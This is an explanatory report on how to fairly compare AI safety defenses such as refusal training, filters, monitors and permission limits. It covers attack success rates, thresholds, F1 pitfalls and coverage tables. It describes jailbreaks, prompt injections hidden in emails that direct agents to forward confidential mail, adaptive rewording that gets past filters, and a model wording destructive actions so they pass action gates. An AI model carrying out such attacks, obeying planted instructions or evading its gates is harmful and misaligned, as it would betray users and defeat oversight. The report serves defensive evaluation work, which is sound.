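# Comparing AI safety defenses fairly when they cover different threat models

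## What the defenses are and how their results are expressed

AI safety defenses are measures meant to keep people from misusing an AI system, outsiders from hijacking it, or the system itself from misbehaving. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train the models to refuse certain requests and usually add software that checks inputs and outputs. Developers test these defenses by attacking them, then publish the percentage of attacks that were blocked or that succeeded. Customers, regulators and other researchers compare these percentages, although the tests behind them often have little in common.

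Two hypothetical products each advertise a 1% attack success rate. One is a chatbot filter. Its maker tested it on 1,000 jailbreaks (inputs by which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden) from a public list, and 10 worked. The other protects an email agent, a program that uses a language model to read and answer its owner's mail. Its maker hid instructions in 1,000 incoming messages, and the agent obeyed 10. These results don't show which product is better. The chatbot filter may be useless against a hidden instruction to forward an email thread to a new address, since that instruction mentions no forbidden topic, and the email defense may do nothing about a user who wants help with a weapon.

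Real products diverge in just this way. xAI, which develops the Grok models, tests them with its own jailbreaks and also with AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an AI agent does office tasks while some of the material it reads carries planted instructions. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the success rates against the "Thinking" version of the model are 2% for user jailbreaks and 5% for planted instructions. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), they are 1% and 33%. Going by jailbreaks, the newer model looks slightly safer, though a gap of one point could easily be noise. Going by planted instructions, it is more than six times as easy to hijack. (The non-thinking version of Grok 4.1 did better than Grok 4.20 on both.)

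### Where a defense can sit

Suppose an attacker sends the email agent's owner a message with a hidden instruction to forward confidential mail to an outside address. A defense could stop this at several points.

The earliest defense is applied in training, when the developer can teach the model to disregard instructions that arrive in the mail rather than from the owner. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does this with reinforcement learning. It shows the model simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewards it for recognizing and refusing them. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found training to be among the most common approaches. Training adds very little cost per request, but the developer has to repeat it for each model and needs access to the model's internals.

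Adding instructions to the prompt, the text the model receives with a request, takes far less work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two methods of this kind. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of that request.

A filter is a separate classifier that blocks or passes the model's input or output. In the email case, an input filter would scan the message before the model reads it, and an output filter would scan the reply before it leaves. Vendors usually sell a filter, or a set of filters and rules, as a single product called a guardrail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, also includes guardrails that inspect the model's internal state while it computes its answer.

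Monitors cover a longer stretch of activity than filters. A monitor watches a model's reasoning, outputs or actions and flags suspicious cases for blocking or review. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classifies such external checks separately from training the model itself. A monitor could catch the email agent starting to forward a thread to a stranger when it was told only to draft replies. In practice, monitors and filters overlap, since a classifier that checks each action before it runs fits either description.

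The last option is to limit what the agent is allowed to do. If it has no permission to write to outside addresses, it can't send the mail there even if it follows the hidden instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes two such measures among its 15 classes of defense: access control and execution isolation (running the agent in a sealed-off environment).

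Developers combine these layers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company's browser agent uses a trained model, probes that scan web content for planted instructions, a classifier that compares each action with the user's request, and an optional list of approved websites for business customers. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and after-the-fact abuse detection.

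Stacking defenses complicates any comparison because a published figure may apply to one layer or to all of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for its browser agent (1.4% in its chart). That figure was for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. Against the model alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Companies also differ in what they test. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the classifiers that protect the model in service. xAI tested with production safeguards in place for its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), so comparing the two companies' jailbreak figures means comparing one layer with a whole stack.

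### The terms of a test

A threat model states who attacks, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much effort they can put in. For example, the attacker might be a stranger who wants the files of an AI agent's owner, can send one email, and never sees the agent's response. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' threat model may have access to only the model's replies or to its full internals, but cannot retrain the model or supply the opening words of its answer. Results under that threat model can't be used to predict what happens when someone downloads an open model and retrains it.

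In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. A typical case is a person who presents a forbidden request as research for a novel. Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Testers have to define "most", and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters.

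In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the user. Anthropic gives the example of a vendor's inquiry that contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential". Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

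Labels vary, so they are worth checking. OpenAI uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override system or developer instructions, which is much closer to what this report calls a jailbreak. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in third-party content.

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defense being tested, such as a file of jailbreaks that worked on last year's models. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or searches for to beat a particular defense, for example by rewording a message until it gets past a filter. The two can produce very different success rates. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and above 95% for an adaptive search against the same defenses.

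Results on a static test also depend on which models its prompts were written to defeat. OpenAI built the static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra from prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models score worse on it, which OpenAI says is expected. The test shows that Astra resists those prompts, but it is biased in Astra's favor as a measure of how much safer Astra is than its predecessors.

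A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an attack worked. Xu and colleagues write the judge as a function, Judge(R, P), that returns true or false, where R is the model's response and P is the original harmful request. The function uses the original request rather than the disguised version because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. In AgentDojo the judge is a program that checks whether the agent carried out the planted task. In xAI's refusal test it is a separate model. Nasr and colleagues warn that model judges can be unreliable, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

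The choice of judge affects the result even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the email agent with no permission to write to outside addresses tries to forward the confidential thread and fails, a judge that counts attempts records a successful attack, but one that counts delivered mail records a failed attack.

With a judge in place, the attack success rate (ASR) is simple arithmetic:

ASR = attack goals achieved ÷ attack goals attempted

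If testers try to make the agent leak 200 different files and it leaks 2, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1%. A lower ASR is better for the defender. Some developers instead report the percentage of attacks that fail. OpenAI calls this the "defender success rate", and on indirect prompt injections it rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. This means that attackers' successes fell from 3.77% to 0.21% of queries, a factor of about 18, although the gain looks modest when reported as a defender success rate.

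The ASR also depends on which attacks are counted. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and computed the ASR over only the attacks that the model encountered, because an agent sometimes never opens the page that contains the attack. Counting every planted attack would have lowered the ASR and made the same behavior look safer.

### The two-by-two table

Filters and monitors sort cases into flagged and not flagged, and any case is in truth either an attack or harmless. That gives four boxes. Here is an invented test of an input filter on 100 attacks and 900 harmless requests:

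| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, which is 90 of 100 (top row), or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 18 of 900 (the row below), or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks, which is 90 of 108 (down the column), or about 83%. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic, so a figure from a test set does not apply to a service where attacks are rare.

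Evaluations sometimes report only overall accuracy instead of these separate figures. The filter sorted 972 of the 1,000 cases correctly, so its accuracy is 97.2%. But a filter that never flagged anything would still score 90%, because 900 of the cases are harmless.

Papers and vendors use different names for the same measure. Wang and colleagues report a "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. For Grok 4.1's input filter on restricted biology, xAI reports a "false negative rate", the share of forbidden requests that the filter misses. Both equal 100% minus the detection rate. A filter that blocked every request would score a perfect zero, so these rates mean little without a false positive rate.

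Detection rate and ASR are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a guarded model as successful only if the guardrail allows it *and* the judge finds the model's answer harmful. The filter in the table missed 10 of 100 attacks, so its detection rate is 90% and its pass rate is 10%. If the model refused 7 of those 10 and answered the other 3 harmfully, the ASR is 3%. A vendor could accurately report any of these three figures. With the same filter in front of a model that refuses nothing, the ASR could be as high as 10%.

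### Accuracy, robustness and cost

Most published results describe a defense's accuracy, its robustness, or its burden on users and operators. Accuracy is how well the defense separates attacks from harmless cases on a given test set, measured by the detection rate and the false positive rate together. Robustness is how well it holds up against attackers who are trying to get past it, usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR) for a stated amount of effort. Burden includes refused requests, worse answers, delay and added computing. False positives count toward both accuracy and burden, because each one is a classification error that also causes a legitimate request to be refused.

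A good result on one measure is weak evidence of good results on the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared jailbreak defenses on several open models and found that rule-based defenses reduced task performance the least. Very conservative self-review defenses often made models refuse more harmless requests, and multi-round defenses added the most running time. Xu and colleagues tested 5 defenses against 13 attacks and report that measuring several dimensions often contradicted conclusions based on attack success rate alone.

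A fair comparison needs accuracy, robustness and cost for every defense, measured with the same underlying model, attacks, attacker effort, judge and harmless requests. xAI's results for Grok 4.6 show how much the choice of attacks can matter. On xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, the share that succeeded fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Comparing Grok 4.5's StrongREJECT figure with Grok 4.6's standard figure would suggest a nearly fortyfold improvement, even though Grok 4.6 did worse on StrongREJECT.

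In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI cautions against comparing the scores directly with those in its earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test procedure, and they say their results for the 12 defenses are not necessarily comparable with one another.

The figures for a defense must also all come from a single configuration. Otherwise, a vendor could run a filter at a strict setting on attacks and a lenient setting on harmless requests, then publish a high detection rate and a low false positive rate that no customer would get at the same time.

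## Reading what a paper or vendor reports, and what is left out

Suppose a vendor advertises a filter that blocks 99% of attacks. To compare that figure with another vendor's, a reader needs to know nine things about the test behind it.

1. The version. This means the release, the settings, and whether the figure covers the filter alone or the filter together with a model. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, benchmark their company's attack detector, Gate. They note that customers get a model with extra training on internal data, so its results in service may differ.
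2. The attacks. They may come from a public dataset, from the vendor's own files, or from people who wrote them for this test. An old public set favors defenses developed after it came out.
3. The attacker's knowledge and budget. In a static test each attack gets one try. In a harder test the attacker sees the filter's verdicts and tries again, and the number of tries matters.
4. The judge. In a filter test, the judge usually compares each verdict with a label, so it matters who wrote the labels and what happens when the filter gives no clear verdict.
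5. The threshold. Most filters compute a score, and the operator picks the score above which the filter blocks. This choice, the operating point, fixes the detection rate and the false positive rate together. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people running decision models (fast, cheap classifiers that several companies have recently launched) at the default threshold of 0.50 without checking that it suited the task.
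6. The harmless test set. Lakera, a rival of Gate's makers, advertises a false positive rate as low as 0.1–0.2%. Goehausen and Sousa traced this to Lakera's internal benchmark, with the filter calibrated for each customer. On two public sets designed to expose overblocking, outside researchers measured 12.4% and 17.4%.
7. The sample size, for attacks and harmless cases separately. In one test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), only 6.5% of 945 model replies were harmful. Fifteen more false positives and one more miss were enough to lower precision from 0.689 to 0.568.
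8. Delay and price. An average can hide slow cases: Gate's median delay is 53 milliseconds, but one request in twenty takes 571 or more. Wang and colleagues found that guardrail evaluations frequently overlook computing cost and false positives. Fiddler's *2025 benchmarks report* is an exception on cost, since the vendor compares guardrails on speed, price and accuracy.
9. The tester. Vendors often test their own products against competitors'. Geada, Misiura and Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, compare a family of decision models called Jev with the guardrails of Red Hat, which published the comparison.

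Few published results cover all nine. When Goehausen and Sousa collected figures for competing detectors, they found the false positive rate less often than any other metric. Sellers have a motive to omit an unflattering number, but an accidental omission affects a comparison in the same way.

### Accuracy and F1 as headline figures

Vendors like to condense a test into one score. Overall accuracy is the simplest. F1 is more common in research on guardrails. It combines precision with the detection rate (which many papers call recall):

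F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if both parts are high, so a filter can't reach a good score just by flagging very little. But F1 inherits precision's dependence on how common attacks are. With d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and h for the number of harmless prompts per attack, the formula becomes:

F1 = 2d ÷ (d + 1 + f × h)

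The first two quantities describe the filter at a given threshold. The third describes the test set, and whoever assembled the test chose it.

One vendor's ranking shows how much that choice can matter. In its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, the security vendor GuardionAI ranks its own filter, ModernGuard, first with an F1 of 86.3%. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield is second with 43.0%, ahead of Google's Model Armor and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. ModernGuard caught 84.6% of attacks and flagged 16.3% of harmless prompts, while Prompt Shield caught 27.9% and flagged 2.4%. The precision figures imply that a little under 60% of the test prompts were attacks, far more than most services would see. The table keeps each filter's detection and false positive rates fixed and changes only the share of attacks.

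| Attacks as share of prompts | ModernGuard F1 | Prompt Shield F1 | ModernGuard accuracy | Prompt Shield accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (about the share in the test) | 86% | 43% | 84% | 57% |
| 10% | 51% | 37% | 84% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 15% | 84% | 97% |

Prompt Shield scores higher than ModernGuard on F1 once there are more than about 23 harmless prompts per attack, and on accuracy at a much lower ratio. That doesn't make it the better product. Among 10,000 prompts with 100 attacks, ModernGuard would catch about 85 attacks and flag some 1,600 harmless prompts, while Prompt Shield would catch 28 and flag about 240. A bank and a homework helper could reasonably choose different products, and neither could choose based on F1.

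A vendor's F1 can rise even when its detector raises more false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa report Gate's results at two thresholds. At the stricter one, Gate flags 1.0% of harmless prompts and its F1 is 97.4%. At the looser one, it flags 4.2% of harmless prompts, but its F1 rises to 98.7% because attacks make up about 73% of the samples and the extra catches outweigh the extra false alarms. A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 84.4% on this test. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, Gate's F1 would be about 65% at the stricter threshold and 32% at the looser one. To their credit, Goehausen and Sousa use the stricter threshold for their headline result and publish the rates needed for this calculation.

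### What five current documents state

Readers can easily lose track of the threshold even in a careful document. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced open filter models that sort prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The largest model averages an F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, its closest rival.

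For that average, the team used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, which was loose on two and strict on the other five, as the caption of the results table states. If one mode is used throughout, the average is about 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), and PolyGuard's is higher. The two modes can differ widely on a single benchmark. On ToxicChat, strict mode scores 68.9 and loose mode 82.8, while on Aegis, strict mode scores 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. A customer has to choose a mode without knowing which benchmark the next user's prompt will resemble.

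Settings matter as much when testing a model. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran conversations in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its attack success rate (ASR) in conversations by almost 45 percentage points. The name "Grok 4.1 Fast" alone therefore doesn't identify what they tested, and they list the two modes separately.

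The ranking of the models also depended on the kind of attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 2.74% on single prompts and 24.68% in conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 points lower in conversations. Cisco counts 6,986 conversational attacks, but they come from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attempts within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attacks. Conley and Chang also tested the models without system prompts or filters, so their figures don't measure the security of products built on these models.

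An outside tester removes one source of bias but leaves others. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the tests for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models are among those compared. It says it did the analysis independently, and it discloses more than is usual, including the exact instructions for each model, the hardware, and the timing method. The headline score is an equally weighted average of F1 on three public datasets. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 13% on ToxicChat and 62% on XSTest. This difference in scale makes the average hard to interpret. The Allen Institute for AI created both the third dataset, WildGuardTest, and one of the filters tested, WildGuard.

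| Document | Who ran the test | What it states | What is missing or outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | The developer | Model sizes, named benchmarks, F1 in each mode | In the main results: an average for one fixed mode, and the detection and false positive rates behind F1 |
| Goehausen and Sousa | The detector's vendor | Rule for setting the threshold, 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets, false positive rate, delay | Attackers who adapt; results for the model that customers get |
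| *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* | The vendor of the top-ranked filter | Detection rate, false positive rate, precision and delay | In the ranking: product versions, thresholds and number of prompts |
| Conley and Chang | A security vendor testing other companies' models | Model names, number of prompts, ASR for two kinds of attack | The filters and system prompts of finished products |
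| Artificial Analysis | A benchmarking company, with NVIDIA | Instructions, datasets, hardware, delay | Price; attackers who adapt; a check for overlap with training data |

### Test data that resembles the training data

Developers build most filters by training a classifier on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. If some of those examples reappear in the test, the filter may recognize them without having learned anything about attacks in general. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because prompts from one dataset tend to share a format, a length and a vocabulary.

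Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, such as Enron company emails. A classifier can do well on such a collection by learning that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. The prompts did contain such clues, since a separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

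The usual method, cross-validation, splits the pooled prompts into parts, trains on some and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time and testing on it. Both were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The official test sets did not show this drop, since they came from the same sources as the training data, and the AUC on them was 0.997. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

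AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so a drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may be worse than it sounds. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), two detectors for Llama 2 with AUCs of 0.935 and 0.937 caught only 12.5% and 22.0% of attacks at thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

Gate's headline F1 comes from ordinary cross-validation, so the version tested had trained on other prompts from the same datasets. Lakera's scores come from outside tests of a finished product whose training data Lakera's rivals don't know, which makes Goehausen and Sousa's comparison of the two uneven. As a check, they also held out whole datasets from training, and Gate scored well below the average on one built around role-play.

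A detector may fail on new data because the data tests for a different threat, not only because its earlier test overlapped with public data. In *GuardNet* (2026), a prompt injection detector from the company Protect AI has a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. *GuardNet* attributes this drop to memorization. But a plain request for something harmful contains no injection, so a detector that flags only injections would be expected to score zero on these prompts.

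### The ten-guardrail study of November 2025

The academic paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute, among others, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The results are harder to interpret because of the mix of prompts and their overlap with training data. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and many presented a harmful request as corporate or research work. The test ran each prompt once on each model, and a program converted the answer into "refuse" or "allow".

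Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public data and concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly by how well they generalize.

Accuracy exaggerates some of these falls because harmless prompts make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. (The 500 is Young's stated total, though the listed sources add up to 100 more.) Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, lets most prompts through. Over the whole test, it was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones. Applying those rates to both sets gives 51% accuracy on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, a fall of 24 points with no change in how the filter treats attacks. Young measured a fall of 26 points,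 from 51.1% to 24.8%, so the different mix of prompts could account for almost all of it.

This correction accounts for only about 3 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall. The model was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 new attacks, or 36%, compared with about 90% of the public ones.

The reason for the drop is less clear. The new prompts were unfamiliar, but they were also a different type, with the harmful purpose hidden behind a professional setting. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate memorization from the change in prompt type. Testing new prompts written in the blunt style of the public ones would help separate the two. Some labels are also debatable. One printed example of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many companies would want their chatbot to answer. The annotators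 applied the labels consistently (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a given customer might label the prompts differently.

The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and some of its categories have only 10 prompts. Young notes that the way it was written may have favored styles of attack that were expected to work.

The models also didn't run at comparable thresholds. Young used default configurations, and the error rate on harmless prompts ranged from 0.6% to 35.9%. Qwen3Guard's result depends on whether a "controversial" verdict counts as a refusal, and a harmful request in professional language is the kind that might get that verdict.

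Accuracy in this study also reflects cases where the filter gives no usable verdict. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right on 49.9% of harmful prompts, but according to Young's error analysis it allowed only 12.5% of them. The remaining 38% or so apparently produced no usable verdict. In some cases the model answered the request instead of classifying it. Whether prompts without a verdict would get through in practice depends on how the surrounding software handles them.

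Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between public and new prompts, 6.5 points, so Young suggests it for services that expect unfamiliar attacks. A small gap is a weak recommendation by itself, since a filter that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored 56.2% on public prompts and 49.7% on new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B scored 84.8% and 46.9%. The model with the smaller gap was therefore almost 29 points worse on public prompts and only 3 points better on new ones, and that 3-point advantage is well within the margin of error.

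## Setting out which attacks each defense is meant to stop

The ten guardrails in Young's study were all meant to sort harmful requests from harmless ones, but buyers often have to choose between defenses that do different jobs. In that case, a percentage score means little until they know which attacks each developer set out to stop and which of those anyone has tested. A coverage table lists this on one page and shows gaps that are easy to miss in a product description.

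### Building a coverage table

Each row describes one kind of attack by five features. The attacker may be the user, a third party or the model itself. The goal may be a forbidden text or a harmful action, such as sending out a private file. The channel, or route the attack takes, may be a chat message, a web page or a tool call (an AI agent's request to run a command or use another program). The other features are the number of turns and the attacker's access, meaning what the attacker can see and change. A full threat model would also state how much effort the attacker can spend.

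Each column is a defense, and each cell gets one of three labels. "Claimed and tested" means the developer says the defense stops this attack and someone has published a test. "Claimed but untested" means the developer says so but no one has published a test. "Out of scope" means the developer makes no such claim.

*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate language model between a user and a chatbot. The model checks what a request would really accomplish, whether the user claims unverified authority, whether the conversation is escalating, and whether the reply is harmful. Any one check can block the exchange. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studies gates that inspect an agent's actions before they run. One gate is a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others are language models acting as judges. *The Framing Gap* (2026) covers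 agents that leak secrets after reading planted instructions, and one of its defenses is a list of approved destinations for outgoing data.

| Attacker | Goal | Channel | Turns | Access | Cognitive Firewall | Action gates | Approved destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Harmful text | Chat | One | Sees replies | Claimed and tested | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| User | Harmful text | Chat | Several | Sees replies | Claimed and tested | Out of scope | Out of scope |
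| User | A false "safe" verdict from the checking model | Chat | One or more | Sees replies | Claimed but untested | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Outside third party | Secret data sent out | Material the agent reads | One | Can plant text | Out of scope | Claimed but untested | Claimed and tested |
| The model itself | Destructive action | Tool call | One | Doesn't know the gates | Out of scope | Claimed and tested | Out of scope |
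| The model itself | Destructive action | Tool call | One | Knows the gates and words the action to pass them | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

No row contains two tested defenses, so the table can't show which defense is better. A customer who installed all three would still be unprotected against the attack in the last row.

Filling in the cells takes some judgment. Guida and colleagues restricted the checking model to fixed labels partly to make it harder to trick, but they didn't test such tricks. Since one model runs all four checks, a single successful trick could flip all four results. Yang's gates should catch a harmful action whoever caused it, but the test actions came from written collections rather than from hijacked agents, so the third-party cell is marked "untested". This also weakens the "tested" label one row down, because no model misbehaved in that test either.

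The label "tested" can also rest on very few cases. Guida and colleagues measured the check on false authority with 16 probes, and the firewall blocked 12 of them (75%, with a 95% interval from roughly 51% to 90%). The number of cases is therefore worth writing next to the label.

### Different goals, different attackers, different units

Two published figures can differ because the attacks had different goals, the attackers had different power, or one test covered a component and the other a whole system.

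A jailbreak usually aims at harmful text, while a prompt injection usually aims at an action. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), research on injections through third-party content turned a problem of conversational misuse into one of application security. Wang and colleagues tested jailbreak guardrails built on language models against 203 prompt injections. Such guardrails read the hostile text themselves, so an injection could have diverted them from checking for threats. None did, but the guardrails' ability to detect the injections was "modest at best".

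Attacks can have different goals even when they all come from the user. In some of Guida and colleagues' probes, called authority probes here, the user falsely claims to be a developer or says that the chatbot's rules have changed. The attack works if the chatbot accepts the claim, even if it never produces harmful text. A judge that looks for harmful text would score these attacks near zero however often they worked, and Guida and colleagues counted blocks instead. The filter Llama Guard 3 held the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% on direct harmful requests, but it blocked only 6% of the authority probes, or one in 16. Llama Guard 3 was built to recognize harmful content, so "out of scope" is probably a fairer label for the second result than "failed".

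Attackers with the same goal can differ in power, and their budget is a poor guide to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested attacks on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model from 2023. An automated search succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model. A second attack, in which an attacker model rewrites its own prompts, got past the same guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

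The choice of what to test, the filter alone or the whole system, causes the errors that are hardest to notice. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard as an input filter and as an output filter, protecting Llama 3 8B against nine kinds of jailbreak. It let through 70.4% of attacks as an input filter and 22.5% as an output filter. The attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system was 22.7% with the input filter, 22.5% with the output filter, and 23.7% with no filter. Choosing the output filter because of its lower pass rate would therefore reduce the system's ASR by only 0.2 percentage points compared with the input filter.

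The pass rates differ so much because an input filter has to judge every attack, while an output filter's pass rate counts only the harmful replies it misses and so excludes attacks that the model refused. In the same study, a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, let 95.8% of the attacks through, yet the system's ASR was 23.9%. A vendor who quoted only the 23.9% would make the opposite error by crediting the filter with Llama 3's refusals.

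### Rankings that reverse

Which of two defenses ranks higher can depend on the attack, even when the goal, the model and the unit stay the same. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak benchmark from China Telecom's AI institute, ran 19 attacks against 29 defenses on Vicuna-7B. The table below shows the results for a perplexity filter and for Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta trained on known attacks. The last row is the plain average of the 19 attacks.

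| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, perplexity filter | ASR, Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Search | 67% | 25% | 58% |
| RENE | 47% | 34% | 3% |
| GPTFUZZER | 72% | 14% | 23% |
| PAIR | 74% | 53% | 1% |
| Average of all 19 | 51% | 27% | 22% |

The perplexity filter looks more than twice as good as Prompt Guard under Random Search, but Prompt Guard looks eleven times as good under RENE, probably because the two attacks produce different kinds of text. Random Search alters a prompt by trial and error, which tends to leave improbable strings that no person would write, and a perplexity filter is designed to catch these. RENE rewords the request and sets it inside a scenario, so the prompt reads like ordinary prose but may well resemble the jailbreaks in Prompt Guard's training data.

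Prompt Guard has the lower ASR on 12 of the 19 attacks, the perplexity filter has the lower ASR on 6, and they tie on one. A vendor of perplexity filters could build a benchmark from only those 6 attacks and accurately report that the filter beats Prompt Guard on all of them. Averaging over all 19 doesn't establish which defense is better either, because it treats the attacks as equally common, and they may not be.

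Vicuna-7B is far weaker than current models, and the benchmark's defense results do not include false positive rates. The table illustrates how a ranking can reverse and should not be used to choose a product.

Guida and colleagues found a newer case with two filters that are closer in design. On 100 direct requests to a Mistral model, the ASR was 1% with Llama Guard 3 and 26% with Google's ShieldGemma. On 50 conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, it was 36% with Llama Guard 3 and 22% with ShieldGemma. That second gap is 18 successes against 11, which chance could produce. The counts of blocked conversations are firmer: Llama Guard 3 stopped one of the 50 before any harm, and ShieldGemma stopped 14. A company whose users ask one question at a time and a company that runs long chats could read the same results and buy different filters. (ShieldGemma also refused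 18% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3.)

### From bare models to whole systems

Most jailbreak research measures how well attacks work on a model without filters, but people mostly use these models through products that have them. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the reported danger remains when filters are included. They ran ten attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and passed both the prompts and the replies through six filters. Their pass rate is the share of attacks for which a filter flags neither the prompt nor the reply.

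Attacks with high success rates on undefended models often did badly against filters. The strictest filters, Prompt Guard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, let through under 5% in most cases, while the others often let through 20% to 40%. TAP, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request, succeeded 88% of the time against undefended Vicuna-7B. The false positive rates were measured on harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

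| Filter | Pass rate for TAP on Vicuna-7B | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | 1% | 14% |
| LlamaGuard | 10% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 14% | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 34% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 58% | 6% |

Prompt Guard's perfect pass rate is not useful evidence because it also flagged every harmless request in this setup. Only o3 therefore supports the "under 5%" result, and it refused about one in seven harmless requests on sensitive topics. InjecGuard detects prompt injections, so its 58% may reflect its scope more than its quality.

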